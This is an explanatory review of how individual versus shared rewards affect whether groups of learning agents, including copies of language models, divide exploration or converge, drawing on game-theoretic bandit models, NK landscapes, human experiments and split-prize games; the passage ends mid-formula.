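# Individual rewards and the division of exploratory work among learning agents

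## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Groups often search for good solutions together, as when firms in an industry look for better products or teams of AI agents look for better code or experiments. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm or a program. On many problems the group does better if its members divide the exploring, with some trying new options while others build on what already works, or with each trying something different. A lasting pattern of this kind is called a division of exploratory labor. The question is whether agents rewarded only for the results of their own actions will keep up such a division or drift to one common strategy, and whether agents that are all rewarded for the group's result do better.

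Ten agents might be looking for the best design of some device. In every round, each agent tests one design and earns its score, and all ten can see what the others tested and how it scored. The best design so far scores 60. An agent can test it again and earn another 60, or it can test an unknown design, which will probably score less but might score 90. If it does score 90, the other nine can switch to it in the next round without having risked a low score themselves. Each agent would therefore prefer that another agent test the unknown designs. Economists call it free riding when agents leave the risk of exploring to others and use what they find.

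*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) reports a similar experiment. Ten copies of a language model chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs for 100 rounds. Each copy earned only its own payoffs and could use part of a fixed computing budget to look up a peer's last choice and its payoff. With one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, the ten copies soon used far fewer distinct options than ten copies that could not see each other. The isolated copies also earned only their own payoffs, so the comparison shows an effect of seeing others but does not test the effect of individual rewards.

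### Exploration, rewards and policies

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes exploration as the pursuit of new possibilities and exploitation as the use of old certainties. In a group, a possibility can be new to one agent but already known to another. In the example, an agent explores when it tests a design whose score nobody in the group knows, and exploits when it tests a design with a known score, whoever found it. An agent that copies is therefore exploiting, even if it has never used the design before. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) makes the same distinction. *Human Collective Intelligence under Dual Exploration-Exploitation Dilemmas* (Toyokawa, Kim and Kameda, 2014) points out that the trade-off then arises both within and between individuals, because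 each must divide its own time between exploring and exploiting, and each may prefer to rely on the others' discoveries.

Under individual reward, each agent's payment depends on the result of its own actions. Under shared reward, every agent receives the same payment, which depends on the group's result. That result could be the sum of the ten scores or only the best of them. If only the best score counts, a failed test does not lower the group's result as long as one other agent stays with the 60. Individual rewards can also depend on what others do, for instance when agents that make the same discovery split one prize.

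A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent could take, given what it observes. An agent learns a policy by reinforcement when it acts, receives a reward, and makes the actions that led to higher rewards more probable. A policy can also depend on the agent's history, which is how a language model can change its behavior during an experiment even though its weights stay fixed.

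March argued that learning from experience tends to favor exploitation, because the returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later, and often go to someone far from the person who explored. Uncertainty and delay affect a lone learner as much as a member of a group. So if individually rewarded agents stop exploring, that alone is not evidence that individual reward made them stop. We would also need to know that agents with a shared reward keep exploring on the same task.

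### Three meanings of diversity

When researchers call a group diverse, they may mean that some agents explore while others exploit, that the agents explore different places, or that they have different policies. A group can have any one of these properties without the other two, as some variants of the ten-agent example show.

| What the ten agents do | Some explore while others exploit | Agents explore different places | Agents have different policies |
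|---|---|---|---|
| The two lowest scorers both test the next untried design on a common list, and the other eight repeat the best design | Yes | No | No |
| Each agent tests the untried design that carries its own number | No | Yes | No |
| All ten repeat the best design. They would abandon it at different scores, but its score never falls that far | No | No | Yes |

In each of the top two rows, all agents follow the same rule but behave differently because the rule refers to something that varies between them, a score in one row and a number in the other. The rows also differ in coverage, the set of distinct options that the group has tried. Two agents that test the same design add one option to coverage per round, while ten agents with ten different numbers add ten.

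*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formal criterion for policies. Two agents with the same possible observations and actions have different policies if their action probabilities differ for at least one observation. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) measures how much a group's policies differ. For each pair of agents and each observation in a chosen set, it computes the distance between the two agents' action distributions, which is roughly how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The group's behavioral diversity is the average over all pairs and observations. This value depends on which observations are in the set. For example, agents that differ only in when they would abandon a design score zero if the set contains only situations they actually met. High diversity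 also does not guarantee that the differences help the agents find anything.

A role can also be situational or persistent. A situational role passes to whichever agent is in the situation. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of two robots that carry a package and run the same policy. The policy can detect which robot is at the back and make it behave differently from the one in front. If the robots trade places, they trade behaviors too. A persistent role stays with the agent when its situation changes, and "role" without an adjective will mean this kind. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) reports a rough threshold that robotics researchers have used, by which an agent is specialized if it keeps one role for more than half of its operational lifetime.

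Observers can easily mistake one kind for the other. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that different behavior under one policy does not establish that the agents are of different types. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, found that teams with separate policies lost their advantage once agents could observe enough, since agents with identical policies could then act differently as well. The distinction matters for individual reward because an agent that explores permanently bears the whole burden of exploring and so has a standing reason to stop. If agents take turns exploring, the burden evens out over time.

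### Local peaks and the NK landscape

If every small improvement leads toward the best design, a group has little need to divide its exploring. Much of the research therefore uses problems on which small improvements can lead to a dead end. The usual choice is the NK landscape, an artificial search problem in which a solution is a string of N bits, each representing a yes-or-no choice. Each bit contributes a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its own value and the values of K other bits, and the string's payoff is the average of these contributions. In the standard version, described in *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007), the contributions are random numbers.

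A small example with N = 3 and K = 1 can use hand-picked numbers. Let each bit's contribution depend on itself and the next bit, and let the first bit count as the one after the third. The contribution is 0.6 if both bits are 0, 0.9 if both are 1, and 0.15 if they differ. The string 110 then has contributions of 0.9, 0.15 and 0.15, and a payoff of 0.4. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| Strings | Payoff |
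|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 0.3 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 0.4 |
| 111 | 0.9 |

Suppose an agent searches by changing one bit at a time and keeps a change only if the payoff rises. At 000, every change lowers the payoff from 0.6 to 0.3, so the agent never leaves, even though the payoff at 111 is 0.9. The string 000 is a local peak, which *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes* (2013) defines as a point whose one-change neighbors all have lower payoffs.

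Ten such agents now start at 100, where the payoff is 0.3, and each picks the bit to change at random. All three possible changes are improvements. One leads to 000, where no further improvement is available. The other two lead to 110 and 101, from which the only further improvement is the step to 111. An agent working alone therefore ends at 0.9 two times out of three and at 0.6 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. If the agents instead see each other's strings and copy any that has a higher payoff than their own, the average final payoff falls to just over 0.6. This is because there is a 98 percent chance that at least one agent is at 000 after the first round, and its payoff of 0.6 is then the highest the others can see. Agents at 0.4 gain 0.2 immediately by copying it but can no longer reach 0.9. Copying would have raised the average to 0.9 if one agent had started at 111, because the others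 would have joined it within a round.

The number of local peaks depends on K. With K = 0 there is only one peak, and an agent that changes one bit at a time will reach it. With K at its maximum of N − 1 there are very many peaks, and such an agent tends to get stuck after a few steps. Barkoczi and Galesic simulated 100 agents on landscapes with N = 15. At K = 0, every learning rule they tried eventually brought the whole group to the best solution. At K = 7, agents that copied the best performer in a sample of the others soon converged on a single solution, typically an inferior one. An experiment on a smooth landscape therefore cannot show much harm from convergence, however the agents are rewarded.

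### Entropy as a measure of diversity

To follow convergence over time, researchers need a number for how spread out a group is. A common one is Shannon entropy. One sorts the agents into categories by what they do, writes pᵢ for the share of agents in category i, and computes

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in units of bits. If ten agents split evenly between two designs, both shares are 0.5 and H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. If nine test one design and one tests another, H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. Ten agents on the same design give 0, and ten on ten different designs give log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits.

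Entropy depends only on the share of agents in each category, so it does not measure how much the categories differ. Huot and colleagues compare two groups that each contain three identical agents and one outlier. Both have an entropy of 0.811 bits, although the outlier barely differs from the rest in one group and differs greatly in the other. Their remedy is to repeat the calculation for finer and coarser categories and add up the results. Entropy is also the same, 0.47 bits for a 9–1 split, whether the same agent stands apart in every round, which would suggest a role, or a different one does each time. Higher entropy is not always better, since a problem may need exactly one explorer among ten agents.

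### Why groups converge

A group can converge on one strategy for at least three separate reasons. The first is incentives, when agents adopt the strategy because it earns them the most reward and would act differently under another reward rule. The second is copying, when agents do what they have seen others do, whether or not the reward rule favors it. Third, the agents may have been alike from the start. Ten copies of one program with the same information will tend to make the same choice even if they never see each other and receive no reward. Parameter sharing, which means running all agents on one set of learned weights, builds in this similarity.

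In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) isolated copying by keeping payoffs fixed and varying only which agents could observe which others. Ten identical language-model agents played six games. In five of them, agents moved toward the past actions of the peers they observed, more than the trend in the whole group would explain. In the sixth, where crowding lowers everyone's payoff, they moved away from those actions.

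*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment that bears on how agents' initial similarity affects their exploration. Two teams of nine AI research agents worked on the same problem and tried to improve the same score. The agents on one team each received a distinct research direction at the outset, and those on the other did not. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few types of idea, and the entropy of their ideas collapsed. Agents on both teams could read each other's findings, so copying may have added to the effect, but rewards cannot explain the difference because both teams had the same score to improve.

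To isolate the effect of incentives, researchers have to change the payment rule and keep everything else the same: the task, the number of trials, what agents can observe, how they learn, and how alike they are at the start. This is hard because agents also learn from their payments, so changing the rule changes the information they receive. If the shared reward is the average of ten scores, an agent that raises its own score by 10 points raises its reward by only 1, and changes in the other nine scores can obscure that increase. Such agents may learn more slowly, so a group that is still exploring may not have finished learning.

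It also helps to vary payment and observation separately, because agents may copy more when copying raises their pay. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) varied both with 141 people in small groups. Participants guessed locations on a map of London and then guessed again, in some trials after seeing the average of their group's first guesses. They earned entries in a prize draw for the accuracy of either their own final guess or the group's average. Seeing the average almost certainly reduced the spread of final guesses when individual accuracy was rewarded (a probability of 99.9 percent), but there was little evidence that it did so when group accuracy was rewarded (73 percent). Individual reward seems to have narrowed the range of guesses only when participants could see the group's average.

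There is reason for some caution about that result. Across all trials, there was only weak evidence that the two payment rules led to different spreads. The feedback also differed, since participants learned whether their own guess was right under one rule and saw the group's final average under the other. And guessing on a map involves no exploration that requires participants to give something up.

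Deffner, Mezey and colleagues (2024) came closer to the question in *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*. Groups of four searched a virtual landscape for patches of coins and could see each other dig. Half of the groups earned money for personal success and half for the group's success, with the same view of the landscape. Where the coins lay in a few rich patches, individual payment raised the probability that participants would break off their own search and head for a successful player by an estimated 0.04 (90 percent interval 0.002 to 0.07). Participants who more often joined others collected more coins themselves, but groups collected more when fewer players shared a patch. Sharing reduced the group's total partly because patches run out, whereas a good design is not used up when ten agents use it.

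## Theory: free riding when one agent's findings are open to all

In the models below, as in the ten-agent example, only the agent that explores gives something up, but all agents can make full use of what it finds. This differs from a prize that several finders have to split. The simplest of these models has a single round and needs only one explorer.

### One exploration is enough

Suppose n agents each decide whether to explore, without knowing what the others will do. Exploring reduces an agent's payoff by c. If at least one agent explores, every agent gains b, and additional explorers add nothing. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. With b = 4 and c = 1, a lone explorer nets 3 and everyone else gets 4.

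If the explorer stopped, it would get 0, and if another agent also explored, its payoff would fall by 1 because it already has the benefit. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Self-interested agents can therefore sustain a division of exploratory labor, and with ten agents the total net payoff is 39, the most the group could achieve. But there are ten such equilibria, one for each possible explorer, and every agent prefers the nine in which someone else explores.

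Agents can use any signal they all observe to decide who explores. If they have numbers, for example, they can take turns in numerical order. Nobody has to enforce the turns, because in each round the agent whose turn it is does best by exploring when the others wait. Over ten rounds, each agent then averages 3.9.

Identical agents without such a signal have to randomize. Let each explore with probability p. An agent that explores nets b − c for certain. An agent that waits gets b unless the other n − 1 agents all wait too, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Agents are willing to randomize only if both actions are equally good:

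b − c = b[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹], and therefore (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b.

The probability that all n agents wait is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). With c/b = 0.25, this is 6 percent for two agents and 21 percent for ten, and it approaches 25 percent as the group grows. A larger group is therefore more likely to have no explorer. Each agent's expected net reward is b − c = 3, the same as if it explored alone, so it gains nothing from the others.

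If every agent instead receives the group's average net payoff, an agent that explores when nobody else does adds nb to the group's total and subtracts c. Agents are willing to randomize when nb(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c, so c/(nb) replaces the ratio c/b. For ten agents, this ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.025, and the probability that nobody explores falls to 0.025^(10/9), or about 1.7 percent.

| Agents and reward | Chance that a given agent explores | Chance that nobody explores | Average net payoff | Average with exactly one explorer |
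|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, individual | 75% | 6% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Two, shared | 88% | 1.6% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Ten, individual | 14% | 21% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Ten, shared | 34% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Shared reward gives the ten agents the right incentive but does not determine which of them explores. On average 3.4 of them do, when one would be enough. Their value of p is the best that ten agents using the same random rule could choose, yet their average payoff is still below 3.9. In this example, a signal that picks the explorer would raise the average payoff of individually rewarded agents by 0.9, compared with 0.6 for switching to shared reward.

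The payment rule matters much more when exploring costs an agent more than that agent can gain from it. If c were 5 instead of 1, no individually rewarded agent would ever explore, even though one exploration would bring ten agents a total of 40. A shared reward would again produce equilibria in which exactly one agent explores.

Learning may also determine which agent explores, as a signal would. Suppose each agent adjusts its own policy and one happens to explore slightly more often than the rest. The others then have less reason to explore, and as they explore less, that agent has more reason to continue. The initial difference can grow until one agent does all the exploring. Agents with shared parameters and identical observations cannot develop different roles in this way, however they are rewarded, because any change to their common policy changes them all in the same way.

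### Exploring over time

With only one round, agents cannot respond to what exploration reveals. Economists model the repeated problem as a two-armed bandit. Each agent keeps choosing between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option that may be better or worse. The risky option has the same quality for all agents, and in the standard version they see each other's choices and payoffs.

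*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) describes two opposing effects in this setting. The first is free riding. The second is the encouragement effect, in which an agent may explore now because doing so brings forward the information it expects from others' later exploration.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analyzed a simpler version. A bad risky option never pays, and a good one pays out at random times. A single success therefore proves that the option is good, while exploring without success makes everyone more pessimistic. In an experiment by Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), reported in *Bandits in the lab*, the safe option pays 10 per second. A good risky option pays 2,500 about once every 100 seconds, or 25 per second on average. At the start, the risky option is equally likely to be good or bad. The game ends at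 a random time, after 120 seconds on average.

Let p now stand for the current probability that the risky option is good. A second of exploring costs an agent 10 − 25p in expected payoff. With probability 0.01p it produces a success, which raises the agent's earnings by 15 per second for the rest of the game, or 1,800 in expectation. A lone agent should stop exploring when the cost equals the benefit:

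10 − 25p = 0.01p × 1,800 = 18p, which gives p = 10/43, or about 0.233.

If N agents want to maximize their joint payoff, each success benefits all of them, and 18p becomes 18Np. Ten agents should then continue until p falls to 0.049. The same calculation gives 0.164 for two agents and 0.127 for three. (Hoelzemann and Klein print lower thresholds for these two cases, which do not follow from the formula they state.)

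Keller and colleagues showed that self-interested agents stop exploring when their belief that the risky option is good falls to 0.233, however many agents there are. This holds when their strategies depend only on the current belief and they switch between the options a finite number of times. They stop there because the last agent to explore counts only its own benefit. In the example, ten agents would explore for a total of about 119 seconds without a success before giving up, the same as one agent alone. The joint optimum is about 297 seconds. If the risky option is good and the game lasts long enough, the self-interested group abandons it 30 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent at the joint optimum.

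The encouragement effect does not arise in this model. As Keller and colleagues explain, it requires that exploring now makes others more likely to explore later, and that their later exploration benefits the first agent. Here, only a success would lead the others to continue, and after a success there is nothing left to find out. Keller and Rady (2010) studied risky options that sometimes succeed even when they are bad, so one success is encouraging but not conclusive. In that case, the encouragement effect appeared in every equilibrium in which agents respond only to the current belief.

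Self-interested agents in these models divide the work, but not permanently. In the two-agent version of Keller and colleagues' model, one agent explores while the other free rides over a range of beliefs above the stopping point. The same agent cannot do all the exploring across this range, because the free rider would have better prospects, and in this model better prospects make an agent more willing to explore. At the upper end of the range, the free rider would want to explore whatever the other did, and the explorer would then prefer to wait. The agents must therefore swap roles at least once. The more evenly they share the burden of exploring, the faster the group learns. If they take an unlimited number of ever shorter turns, the total amount of exploration can come close to the joint optimum, although it still takes too long.

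So a permanent explorer can be stable in the one-round game but not here, if agents respond only to the current belief. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, also allowed agents to react to what others had done earlier. All agents can then explore together under the threat that if one stops, the rest will stop for good. When payoffs fluctuate continuously, so that no single observation changes beliefs by much, this threat can remove the inefficiency altogether if agents can revise their choices often enough. The threat works less well when single successes are very informative, because after a conclusive success everyone wants the risky option and nobody would carry out the threat. In the example above, the agents can then at best explore together until p reaches 0.233. They learn faster than by taking turns but still stop too early.

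How much agents explore also depends on what they can see of each other. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, studied two agents who move alternately and see each other's choices but not the results. With public results, the agents explore too little in every equilibrium. With private results, they explore at least as much as with public ones. In private-result equilibria without randomizing, if no success arrives, they explore between one and two times as much as is best for the pair. An agent that keeps exploring might have had a success, so the other becomes more optimistic and explores longer. This gives each agent a reason to continue even after failing. Agents are rewarded individually in both cases, so at least in this model, the shortfall in exploration comes from combining individual rewards with public results.

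### Bandit experiments with people

Hoelzemann and Klein tested these ideas with 100 participants in groups of two or three. Each group played six games with the payoffs described above. In half the groups, the risky option was either good for all members or bad for all. In the other half, each member's option was good or bad independently, so participants could learn nothing useful from the others. All participants could see their group members' choices and payoffs on screen, and each earned money only from their own choices.

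| | Pairs, common quality | Pairs, independent quality | Trios, common quality | Trios, independent quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent exploring at beliefs where free riding should occur | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time with exactly one explorer, before any success | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches between options, per person and game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Average payoff | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

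Participants explored less and earned more when they could learn from others, although the payoff difference was statistically weak for pairs (p = 0.07). They often left the exploring to one person and switched roles repeatedly. This resembles the turn-taking equilibria more than the equilibrium in which everyone explores together and then stops. Eye-tracking data fit this reading, since participants looked at their partners' payoffs much more when those payoffs were informative.

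It is less clear how much of the reduction was strategic. Participants who could learn from others also explored less at high values of p, where exploring was the best choice whatever the others did. In pairs, they explored 68 percent of the time, against 90 percent with independent options. There was good evidence only for pairs that the gap between the two conditions widened at the beliefs where free riding is advantageous (p-value of 0.04, compared with 0.51 for trios). Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that participants may have meant to free ride but misjudged when to start.

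In *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016) made it easier to decide which player would explore. Two players interacted for two periods, and both knew which of them gave up less by trying the risky option. Participants held back to use the other player's information, but their errors also leaned toward too little exploration in general. In some other experiments, people explored less than predicted even though they had no partner and so could not free ride.

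None of these bandit experiments included a shared reward. They support the prediction that individually paid people free ride on open results, but they don't measure how much more the same people would have explored for a shared reward. The coin-search experiment by Deffner and colleagues compared the two payment rules, but with finds that could be used up.

### How large the free rider's advantage can become

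The bandit models above have one risky option, and agents eventually stop exploring it. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020) studied the case of several options with unknown average payoffs, where an agent has to keep checking them. They measured each agent's regret, the difference between what it would earn by always choosing the best option and what it can expect to earn.

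A learner that does well on every problem of this kind must keep testing options that look inferior, because one of them might be the best and have had an unlucky start. Jung and colleagues proved that such a learner must try every option a number of times that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Each trial of an inferior option loses some expected reward, so regret keeps growing too. The logarithm doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, and the minimum regret from exploring roughly doubles with it.

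A free rider that observes this learner can keep its own regret below a fixed limit forever. It sees a growing number of trials of each option without running them itself, so its chance of misjudging which option is best shrinks quickly. If that chance were 1/t² in round t, for example, the expected number of mistakes over an unlimited number of rounds would be about 1.6. If the learner's average loss per round almost certainly shrinks toward zero, the free rider doesn't need to see the payoffs, only how often the learner chooses each option.

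This last result is compatible with the finding of Renault and colleagues that hiding results increases exploration, because the two models make different assumptions. Jung and colleagues assume that the explorer ignores everyone else, so its choices reveal what it has learned, and it never holds back or misleads. In Renault and colleagues' model, each agent knows that the other is watching and adjusts to it.

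Free riding becomes harder when agents want different things. Jung and colleagues also considered options with several features that agents weight differently. A free rider can still keep its regret bounded if its weights are a suitable combination of the other agents' weights, but it has to know the others' weights and the payoffs they received.

These proofs show how strong the incentive to free ride is, but they do not describe an equilibrium. The free rider does well only because another agent keeps exploring regardless. If every agent switched to free riding, none would explore and there would be no findings to observe.

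### Why a lasting mixture may not help the group

Biologists describe the resulting balance as a producer-scrounger game. Producers search for food, and scroungers eat what producers find. Scrounging yields plenty of food when it is rare and little when it is common, so a population can settle into a lasting mixture. This mixture may leave the group no better off than if everyone searched, even though it looks like a useful division of labor.

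The anthropologist Alan Rogers found this result for learning, now known as Rogers' paradox. *Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?* (de Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2020) summarizes it. In a changing environment, agents can either learn by trial and error or avoid that effort by copying. Copying is better at first, but as it spreads, fewer agents have up-to-date knowledge, and copiers increasingly pick up behavior that no longer works. The payoff to copying falls until it equals the payoff to individual learning, which has not changed. The average payoff is then the same as if nobody could copy.

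Suppose an individual learner nets 3 in every round, as in the one-round game. A copier loses nothing to learning and imitates a randomly chosen agent. It gets 4 if that agent is an individual learner and 0 if it is another copier, whose behavior is out of date. If a share x of a large population learns individually, a copier expects 4x. Copying is better than learning as long as x is above 0.75, so copying spreads until a quarter of the agents copy and everyone averages 3. If only an eighth of them copied, the average would be about 3.06, but individually rewarded agents keep switching to copying until that gain disappears.

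The paradox depends on each agent sticking to either learning or copying, and on individual learners gaining nothing from being copied. De Courson and colleagues describe two proposed solutions that combine the strategies. Agents can try to learn for themselves and copy only if the attempt is inconclusive, or they can copy first and explore only if the copied behavior disappoints. In both cases, agents explore when it is most useful to them, and the average payoff can rise.

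De Courson and colleagues instead changed the reward in a model where agents forecast an event with two possible outcomes. Informed agents do their own research and are right slightly more than half the time. Followers adopt the majority view in a sample of other agents. When there are few followers, they can be more accurate than the informed agents because they combine several independent opinions. As followers become more numerous, they mostly sample each other, and their accuracy falls toward 50%. If agents care only about accuracy, nearly all of them end up as followers, no more accurate than the few who stay informed.

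De Courson and colleagues also rewarded agents for having an audience and let followers prefer sources with unusual opinions. Under some conditions this produced a stable division of labor in which followers were more accurate than informed agents, and informed agents made up for their lower accuracy with a larger audience. This failed when the event was hard to forecast, because some agents took the minority view just to appear original, and followers could not easily distinguish them from agents that had done research. Individual reward may therefore support exploration if agents are also rewarded for being useful to others and someone can recognize a useful finding.

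### A bold minority with shared rewards

Kim, Kilpatrick and Josić (2026) asked in *Daring few, patient many* what division of labor would be best for a group. In their model of animal foraging, agents share information and rewards, and the environment switches at random between a good state and a bad one. In each step, an agent either forages at a cost or stays home. All agents see how many attempts succeeded and hold the same belief about the state, but each has its own confidence threshold for foraging.

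*Division of labor enables efficient collective decision-making under uncertainty* (2026), a preprint, lists the main parameter values. The model has 100 agents. Each foraging attempt subtracts 0.62 from the payoff, if we count a success as adding 1. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 in the good state and 0.2 in the bad one, and the state switches with probability 0.1 per step. Foraging therefore has a positive expected payoff only when the probability of the good state is above 0.7.

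Suppose all agents use 0.7 as their threshold, because each wants a positive expected return from its next attempt. After some failures the common belief drops below 0.7 and everyone stays home. Without new observations the belief drifts back toward 0.5, because the state may have changed, but it never gets back to 0.7. The group therefore stays home forever, even if the good state returns. A single attempt at a belief of 0.5 would lose only 0.12 on average, whereas 100 agents foraging in the good state gain 18 per step.

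Kim and colleagues calculated how many foragers an ideal central planner would send out at each belief about foraging conditions, and showed that a group without a planner can match this exactly if its members have suitable thresholds for foraging. In a large group, most members should wait until they expect a net gain, while a small minority with various lower thresholds keeps exploring even when the expected result is a net loss. The best number of explorers grows only with the logarithm of group size, because each additional explorer has the same expected loss as the one before it but adds less information, since its observations largely repeat what others have already found. If information passes imperfectly between agents, the group needs somewhat more explorers.

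This division is not always worth having. When foraging takes very little effort, everyone should forage, and when it takes a great deal, nobody should. The division also loses its value if the environment changes so fast that information is out of date before the group can act on it.

The uniform group's failure in the model is limited evidence about individual reward. Agents with the 0.7 threshold are self-interested, but they also consider only the next attempt. In Keller and colleagues' model, a lone agent that plans ahead will explore at an expected loss because the information may benefit it later. Kim and colleagues also derived the thresholds from the planner's solution, so their main result does not depend on agents choosing thresholds for their own benefit. In additional simulations, they found that a group with identical thresholds could develop a suitable mixture when agents with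 poor reward histories drew new thresholds, but those agents shared rewards.

The explorers also don't have to be the same individuals throughout. Kim and colleagues showed that otherwise identical agents that decide at random whether to forage can perform almost as well, with different agents exploring at different times.

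## Theory: competition when agents divide a prize for the same find

In the models of the previous section, all agents could make full use of a find, so each preferred to leave the exploring to others. Individual reward can have the opposite effect when a find is worth less to each agent the more agents make it. For instance, several winners may have to split a research prize, or several firms may enter a market with the same product. Each agent then has a reason to search where others do not. Whether this is enough to spread agents out depends on the payment rule and on how much better the best place to search is than the next best.

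### Two searchers and two boxes

A prize lies in one of two boxes, with probability 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Two searchers know these probabilities, and each opens one box without knowing what the other will do. Opening a box costs nothing. If they open different boxes, one of them is certain to find the prize.

Suppose every finder receives the full value of the prize, set at 1. Each searcher then expects 0.7 from the first box and 0.3 from the second, whatever the other does, so both open the first box. The group misses the prize 30 percent of the time.

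Under an equal-split reward, two searchers who open the same box each get half the prize if it is there. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, each expects 0.35 when both open the first box. A searcher that moved to the second box would expect 0.30, so neither moves. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, staying is worth 0.30 and moving is worth 0.40, so one moves and the group always finds the prize. In general, a searcher has a reason to leave a shared first box only if p₂ > p₁/2. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, p₂ has to be above 1/3.

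A shared reward gives both searchers 1 whenever either finds the prize. If the prize is in the first box with probability 0.7 and in the second with probability 0.3, each searcher expects 0.7 when both open the first box and 1 when they separate, so moving gains 0.3. A marginal-contribution reward gives a searcher the difference between the group's result with and without that searcher. When both open the first box, each contributes nothing, because the other would have found the prize anyway. A searcher that moves to the second box contributes 0.3 on average. Under both rules, the gain from moving equals the increase in the group's chance of success, so the searchers separate as long as the second box has any chance of holding the prize.

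As in the volunteer's dilemma, identical searchers have to randomize unless a signal tells them who should do what. Under the equal-split reward at 0.6 and 0.4, let each open the first box with probability s. The two boxes are equally attractive when

0.6(1 − s/2) = 0.4(1 − (1 − s)/2), which gives s = 0.8.

The searchers then open the same box 68 percent of the time, and the group finds the prize only 72 percent of the time. The table gives the corresponding figures for the other rules.

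| Probabilities | Reward | Group's success with a signal | Group's success without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | Full prize for every finder | 70% | 70% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | Equal split | 70% | 70% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | Marginal contribution or shared | 100% | 79% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Full prize for every finder | 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Equal split | 100% | 72% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Marginal contribution or shared | 100% | 76% |

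When the two boxes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 of holding the prize, a signal raises the success of searchers who split the prize by 28 percentage points, while a better payment rule without a signal raises it by only 4. At 0.7 and 0.3, a signal does not help them, because both prefer the first box even when they could coordinate.

### The worst case for a split prize

Computer scientists measure the loss from self-interest with the price of anarchy, the group's best possible result divided by its result in the worst equilibrium. For two searchers who split the prize equally if they open the same box, the ratio is highest when the prize is in the first of two boxes with probability 2/3 and in the second with probability 1/3. If both searchers choose the first box, each expects 1/3 of the prize and would expect the same after moving to the second, so staying together is still an equilibrium.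 The group then finds the prize two times out of three, while searching both boxes would always find it, so the ratio is 1.5.

With N searchers and any number of boxes, the ratio is at most 2 − 1/N. Nakajima (2026) gives a short proof in *The Shared Discovery Paradox* and credits the bound to Martin Gairing's 2009 work on covering games, in which agents choose which targets to cover. Let W be the probability that the group finds the prize in some equilibrium. Since the finders split exactly one prize, W is also the searchers' total expected earnings.

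Now assign each searcher a different box from the best possible set of N boxes, and consider what it would earn by moving there alone. An empty box would pay its full probability, and an occupied one at least 1/N of it. The total from these moves is therefore at least the best possible result minus a fraction 1 − 1/N of the probability in the occupied boxes. That probability cannot exceed W. In an equilibrium no searcher gains by moving, so the total also cannot exceed W. It follows that

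best possible result ≤ W + (1 − 1/N)W = (2 − 1/N)W.

Ten searchers can reach this limit if one box holds the prize with probability 0.5 and ten others hold it with probability 0.05 each. If all ten search the likeliest box, each expects 0.05 of the prize, the same as it would get alone at any other box, so all ten may stay there. They then find the prize half the time, although searching ten different boxes, including the likeliest, would give them a 95 percent chance.

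Under an equal-split reward, the group can therefore lose almost half of what it could achieve, but never more than half. Nakajima notes that the bound also applies to the average result of learning agents that never reach an equilibrium, provided that in the long run none of them could have earned more per round by choosing the same box every time.

### Paying agents for what they add

Shared and marginal-contribution rewards create the same incentive in the two-box example, but agents may learn much more easily from one than from the other. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA developed a theory of how to design rewards for groups of learning agents. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) describes the theory's two requirements for a reward. The reward should be aligned with the group's result, so that an action that raises one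 also raises the other. It should also be learnable, meaning that it depends strongly on the agent's own action and only weakly on other agents' actions.

A shared reward is aligned by definition, but other agents' results can obscure the effect of an agent's own action, as with the earlier reward based on the average of ten scores. A marginal-contribution reward reduces this problem. Suppose nine agents in the two-box problem always cover the first box and sometimes leave the second unopened. A tenth agent earns zero whenever it opens the first box, because it adds nothing there, so any positive reward it gets from trying the second box stands out.

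Wolpert and Tumer's solution was the difference reward

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

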